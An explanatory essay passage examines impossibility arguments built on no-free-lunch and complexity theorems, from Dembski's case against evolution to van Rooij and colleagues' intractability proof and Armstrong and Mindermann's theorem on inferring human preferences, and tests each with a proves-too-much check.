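Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about what "general intelligence" means. Commenters on the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* noticed that LeCun denies that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, yet expects machines to eventually surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent. Most people would call such a machine generally intelligent. The term's meaning has also shifted. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, though he still finds them unable to learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

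They do disagree about how soon such machines will come. LeCun called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50 percent and thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be needed (Fortune, 2026). He didn't expect AGI to come from models built exactly like today's, so he and LeCun agree on more than their exchange suggests.

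LeCun doubts that language models can get there at all. Part of his reason is that they produce text one piece at a time, so that mistakes accumulate. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the chance that n steps are all correct is

(1 − e)^n.

With an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of success is about 37 percent after 100 steps and 0.004 percent after 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. If it corrected nine errors in ten, the chance of success after 1,000 steps would rise to about 37 percent. Researchers can measure how well a model detects its own mistakes, and neither the no-free-lunch theorems nor the definition of "general" affects the result.

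## The same test on other impossibility arguments

Chollet was not the first to use a no-free-lunch theorem to argue that something is impossible. Other writers have used such theorems, or results close to them, to argue against evolution and against the possibility of learning human-like behaviour from data. Applying the same test to these arguments shows where they fail and what remains of them.

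### Dembski's argument against evolution

William Dembski is a leading proponent of *intelligent design*, the view that complex living things must be the work of an intelligent agent. In his book *No Free Lunch* (2002), he applied the search theorem to biology. In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, Häggström (2005) reconstructs the argument for the case of a single species in a fixed environment.

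Evolution counts here as a search algorithm. The points it searches are all DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, about three billion letters, so there are roughly 10^1,800,000,000 of them. A point's value is the fitness of the creature with that sequence, or zero if the sequence doesn't produce a creature.

1. Blind search, which tries sequences at random, would practically never find a complex animal. Häggström agrees, and puts the odds against any one try at somewhere between 10^1,000 and 10^1,000,000,000 to one.
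2. Averaged over all possible fitness functions, no search algorithm does better than blind search.
3. So evolution can't find complex animals either, unless the fitness function happens to suit it.
4. If the fitness function does suit it, an intelligent designer must have arranged that.

The second line is the theorem, which counts against evolution only if the real fitness function resembles one drawn uniformly at random. Häggström shows that in such a draw, changing a single letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as writing a new genome at random, because the fitness of each sequence is independent of all the others. People survive with mutations, so the real fitness function does not resemble a uniform draw.

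In reality, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which Häggström calls *clustering*. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges gives the example of the proteins that let people see red and green, which are about 96 percent alike. The green protein would be very unlikely to arise from scratch, but it is fairly easy to get by modifying the red one.

Clustering can greatly shorten a search. There are 4^100, or about 10^60, sequences of 100 letters drawn from a four-letter alphabet, far too many for blind search. But suppose that one sequence is best and that any other sequence is fitter the more positions at which it matches the best one. Then a search that changes one letter at a time and keeps any improvement has to try at most 300 changes, because each position has only three alternatives. Real fitness functions are much less smooth than this, but weaker clustering also helps.

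The average in the theorem does include the clustered functions, as a defender could point out, but it gives them almost no weight. Suppose fitness has 100 levels, and a biologist measures 1,000 pairs of neighbouring sequences, each pair far from the others, and finds that the two levels in every pair differ by at most one. Under the uniform distribution, a pair has about a 3 percent chance of being that close, so the whole result has a probability of about 1 in 10^1,526. Anyone not committed to the uniform distribution would take this result as strong evidence of clustering. Someone who held on to that distribution would still give the next pair a 3 percent chance of being that close, just as someone who held on to the assumption that a coin was fair would still give the next toss a 50 percent chance of heads after a thousand heads in a row.

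The fourth line uses the uniform distribution differently, as what nature would produce if left alone. Häggström sees no reason to expect this. Like causes tend to have like effects, and scientists can often explain why. For example, most single-letter changes to human DNA make no difference to fitness because most of that DNA doesn't code for anything.

The fourth line also fails the proves-too-much test. Rainwater reaches low ground much faster than a random search of the map would, because neighbouring points on a hillside have similar heights. By Dembski's reasoning, someone must have arranged the hillside to suit the water, but erosion explains its shape well enough. Dembski could accept the conclusion and say that a designer chose the laws of physics. But evolution would then work through those laws, and he would no longer have an argument against it.

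So both halves of the argument go wrong because of the uniform assumption, whereas Chollet's mistake was the standard he set for general intelligence.

Wolpert reviewed the book himself in *William Dembski's treatment of the No Free Lunch theorems is written in jello* (2002), complaining that its argument is too imprecise to be called right or wrong. Häggström therefore refutes a reconstruction of the argument, though he thinks even a rough version is enough to show the error. He also corrects a fellow critic, the biologist Allen Orr, who had objected that the theorem doesn't apply when fitness changes over time. Wolpert and Macready have a version of the theorem for that case, so Orr's objection doesn't identify the faulty premise.

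In *Evolution's Logic of Credulity*, a reply to Orr, Dembski accuses Darwinian thinking of confusing what is realistically possible with what is merely conceivable. He can fairly ask for evidence that evolution could really have taken a particular path. But his own argument requires the real fitness function to be patternless, which is itself only conceivable.

It remains true that evolution by small steps needs a fitness function with enough clustering. Häggström adds that clustering alone doesn't guarantee that evolution will reach the highest peaks. Anyone who believes it can't reach them has to study realistic fitness functions, which the theorem doesn't help with.

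### Problems that are hard only in general

Computer science has theorems about problems that no method can solve in every case. The best known concerns the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. If somebody had written a checker that could, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever and runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop. The checker would be wrong about this program, much as Putnam's learner is wrong about the sequence that reverses its predictions.

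Arguing from the halting problem that nobody can ever know whether a piece of software will finish proves too much, because the same reasoning would apply to a program that counts to ten and stops, which everyone knows will finish. Arbital points out that people can pick programs that do halt, or consider only computations that take less than a quadrillion steps.

The theorem still means that every possible checker must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. It also rules out a compiler that always produces the smallest possible version of a program. Such a compiler would have to recognise every program that runs for ever without doing anything else and replace it with a tiny loop.

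A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method solves every case of such a problem.

*Satisfiability*, or SAT, is an NP-hard problem. For example, a host has conditions such as "invite Anna or Ben, or leave out Carla" and wants to know whether any guest list meets them all. With 100 possible guests, there are about 10^30 lists. If no condition mentions more than two people, the problem is an instance of *2-SAT*. "Invite Anna or Ben" then means that leaving out Anna forces the host to invite Ben, which may force further choices. The host can follow these chains of forced choices. A suitable list exists unless there is some guest for whom an invitation forces the host to leave them out, and leaving them out forces the host to invite them. A computer can check this quickly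 even for thousands of guests.

Arbital's example is protein folding. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain of amino acids is NP-hard in a suitable formal version. If that made every case too hard to solve quickly, the proteins in our cells couldn't fold, because physicists know of no natural process that solves NP-hard problems quickly. In fact, some proteins settle into a shape that doesn't have the lowest energy, and living things use proteins that fold reliably.

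### Whether learning human behaviour is intractable

Some AI companies present human-level AI as inevitable and close. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) disputes this and offers a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. The paper concludes that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

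They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can sample situations together with what people did in them. The conditions are generous. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of at most K bits that, given a situation described by n binary digits, picks a human-like response slightly more often than chance. If |B| responses are possible and |B_s| of them are human-like in situation s, the requirement is

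P(response is human-like) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If ε(n) is 1/n and a situation takes 1,000 digits to describe, the program has to beat chance by only a tenth of a percentage point. Ingenia also needs only a small probability of finding such a program.

Their *Ingenia Theorem* is that no method can do this in polynomial time. Like other results of this kind, it assumes that NP-hard problems cannot be solved quickly, even by computers that use random numbers.

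1. Take samples of strings of digits, each with the label 0 or 1. Somebody promises that either a small, fast program predicts the labels perfectly, or no small program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is the case is intractable.
2. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it these samples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
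3. Run the method several times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they aren't.
5. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible. So Ingenia has no such method.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) applies the test by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. No step of the proof has to change. The proof would then imply that no one can train a program to classify these photographs, but researchers did so in 2012.

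They might just conceivably have succeeded at an intractable task by luck, so Guerzhoy adds a case that leaves no doubt. A learner must sort pictures by whether their average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, is above or below 128. It can try every whole-number threshold and keep the one with the fewest errors. By the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, 10,000 examples bring its expected error to within 1.7 percentage points of the best threshold's.

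Guerzhoy locates the mistake in the second step. Ingenia's method was supposed to work on human behaviour, but the proof gives it samples from Hirahara's problem, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe as having "no special connection to human cognition". A method could work on human behaviour and still fail on Hirahara's problem. The step is valid only if Ingenia needs a method that works for *every* data source a computer can sample from quickly. In that case the theorem is true, but it isn't about human behaviour. It shows that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares the argument to declaring a particular SAT problem intractable without checking whether it is an instance of 2-SAT.

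Van Rooij and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data than Ingenia. But they also made her task harder than the real one by requiring success on every source of data, so their result is not a lower bound.

In their paper, they respond to apparent counterexamples by arguing that existing AI systems only look human-like and that rigorous tests reveal large errors. This may be true of many systems, but it can't save the proof, because a program's success at sorting pictures is real and anyone can measure it by counting correct answers. The hard cases in their proof are also sorting tasks, with only two possible answers, so it would not help them to object that sorting pictures is a narrow task while human cognition is open-ended, a distinction they draw elsewhere in the paper.

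Human learning raises the same difficulty. Children learn to behave like the people around them, and van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that human thinking is a kind of computation. Children also ask questions and get corrected, so the comparison with Ingenia isn't exact. But they probably succeed because they start with a suitable inductive bias, as Chollet argues. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find a suitable bias for a machine, but nobody has proved that they can't.

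Gyges calls the paper's reasoning a counting argument like those of creationists, because it includes an estimate that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. The comparison is unfair, because the proof doesn't depend on that estimate. But Gyges is right that a large number of possibilities doesn't make a task hopeless. A phone's autocorrect, for example, beats chance without checking every possible text.

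This is an odd argument for these researchers to make, since several of them have used a similar test on other people's theories. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, including van Rooij, 2020) notes that choosing a rational action is NP-hard or worse on the usual formal accounts, although people have to act with limited brains. Researchers usually respond by revising the account. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* (Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt, 2024) states the general rule that a plausible theory of cognition can't include computations for which no efficient procedure exists. By the same standard, a formal account of learning on which sorting pictures by brightness is intractable needs revision too.

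To repair the proof, someone would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. They could try to focus on occasions when people carry out complicated algorithms. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is too small. If they use pen and paper and the data include their notes, learning becomes easier, and easier still if the data include a written program for the algorithm.

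Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also tests the broader claim that no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language. He argues that since the Earth has produced such beings, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This goes too far, because intractability describes how the effort grows over all cases of a problem, and a process can solve one large case without providing a fast method for the rest. Evolution does show that the task was feasible at least once, which refutes anyone who thinks the theorem rules it out.

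Van Rooij and colleagues were arguing against the claim that human-level AI is *inevitable*. Guerzhoy agrees with them that nobody has proved that either.

### Inferring what people want

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a person's preferences from their behavior. Researchers hope to use it to give AI systems goals that people would endorse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a no-free-lunch theorem for this task in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

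They divide a person into two parts. The *reward function* R records how much she values each action in each situation, and the *planner* p turns these values into her complete behaviour π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose that a hotel guest orders oatmeal every morning, although the menu also has pancakes. All of the following explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she decides |
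|---|---|
| Oatmeal | Orders what she wants most |
| Anything but oatmeal | Orders what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | Orders oatmeal whatever she wants |
| Pancakes | Orders out of habit without reading the menu |

In general, any reward function fits any behaviour, because for each reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour. More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

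An observer who can't rule out any reward function also can't act safely on the person's behalf. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that for every policy a machine could follow, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss. For example, if the hotel has to choose the guest's breakfast without knowing what she likes, it can toss a coin between oatmeal and pancakes. Its expected loss is then half of the worst possible, and no other way of choosing guarantees a smaller one.

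Lattimore and Hutter showed that a preference for simple explanations helps in ordinary learning problems, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, in a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the behaviour by applying one to the other. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself: K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c, for some small constant c.
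2. "She wants nothing and simply does π" takes only a few more bits to describe than π, so it is among the simplest explanations. So is "she wants to do exactly π, and does what she wants".
3. For any explanation, one can reverse both the reward function and the planner, as in the first two rows of the table. This adds only two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

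They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is *more* complex than the ones in step 2, because it has to specify every human bias. In one experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and those digits then affected how much they offered for goods. The effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim about complexity as a conjecture, but the reversal in step 3 doesn't depend on it.

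Simplicity fails here because the guest's four explanations all predict the same thing, oatmeal tomorrow. The functions f₁ and f₂ from the earlier example with the numbers 0 to 18 make different predictions, so a further observation can show that one of them is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann see this failure of simplicity as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

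If Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem showed that no machine could ever learn what people want, it would show that no person could either, yet friends often choose good presents for one another. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this objection themselves and point out that their theorem applies to humans too. People must therefore rely on something besides behaviour and simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, meaning shared beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An example might be that someone who screams and pulls a hand off a hot stove didn't want to be burnt.

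People's ability to judge what others want is a weaker counterexample than picture sorting, where anyone can count the errors. When a person says that a friend judged her wishes correctly, her statement is more behaviour to interpret, and we need normative assumptions to take her at her word. People also disagree about why others act as they do. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. Even people's descriptions of their own values can change with the order of the questions. But hardly anyone would give up the belief that people often know roughly what others want, so the theorem can't show that inferring it is hopeless.

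The practical advice for engineers still holds. To learn human preferences, a machine needs some normative assumptions from the start, and it can't acquire them by observing people for longer. The common assumption that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes, is too strong because human errors are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weaker assumptions will be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

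### When a theorem does bind

The second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual-motion machines, also limits engines that take in heat at a temperature T₁ and release what they can't use at a lower temperature T₂. The share of the heat that they can turn into work is at most

1 − T₂/T₁,

with both temperatures in kelvins. If the steam in a power station is at 800 kelvins and the river that cools it is at 300, the limit is 62.5 percent. No improvement in design can get around this. Applying the argument to other engines, old or new, always leads to true conclusions.

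People can still draw false conclusions from it. Suppose someone argues that the second law forbids order to increase, so life can't have become more complex. By the same argument, a freezer couldn't turn water into ice. The law is correct, but the linking premise is wrong, because the law only forbids a decrease in the *total* disorder of an isolated system. A freezer offsets the order in the ice by warming the kitchen, and the Earth isn't isolated, since it receives sunlight and gives off heat.

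The usual explanation of the second law of thermodynamics also gives equal weight to every possibility. If each of 100 gas molecules is equally likely to be in either half of a box, the chance that all are in the left half is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. A litre of air has more than 10^22 molecules, so nobody will ever see all its air gather on one side. An argument is therefore not wrong just because it assumes a uniform distribution. Experiments support that assumption for gas molecules, but the evidence about DNA and compressible data sets counts against it for fitness functions and learning problems.

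The theorems also differ in what they rule out. The second law limits every engine, whereas the halting theorem, like the no-universal-learner theorem, establishes only that every method fails in *some* case. That is enough to refute anyone who promises a method for all cases. To use it against someone with a particular problem to solve, one has to show that the problem is among the hard cases, and van Rooij and colleagues didn't show this for human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does apply to the actual task of inferring preferences, but only to observers who make no assumptions about the people they observe.

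Even the averaged no-free-lunch theorem limits learners when its condition is true, and people can make it true. In a *one-time pad*, a kind of secret code that Guerzhoy mentions, the sender tosses a fair coin for each binary digit of a message and flips the digit if the coin lands heads. Only the sender and the receiver have the list of tosses, and they never use it again. Every possible list is equally likely, so any learner, human or machine, that intercepts a million digits of the coded message still has exactly a 50 percent chance of predicting the next one.
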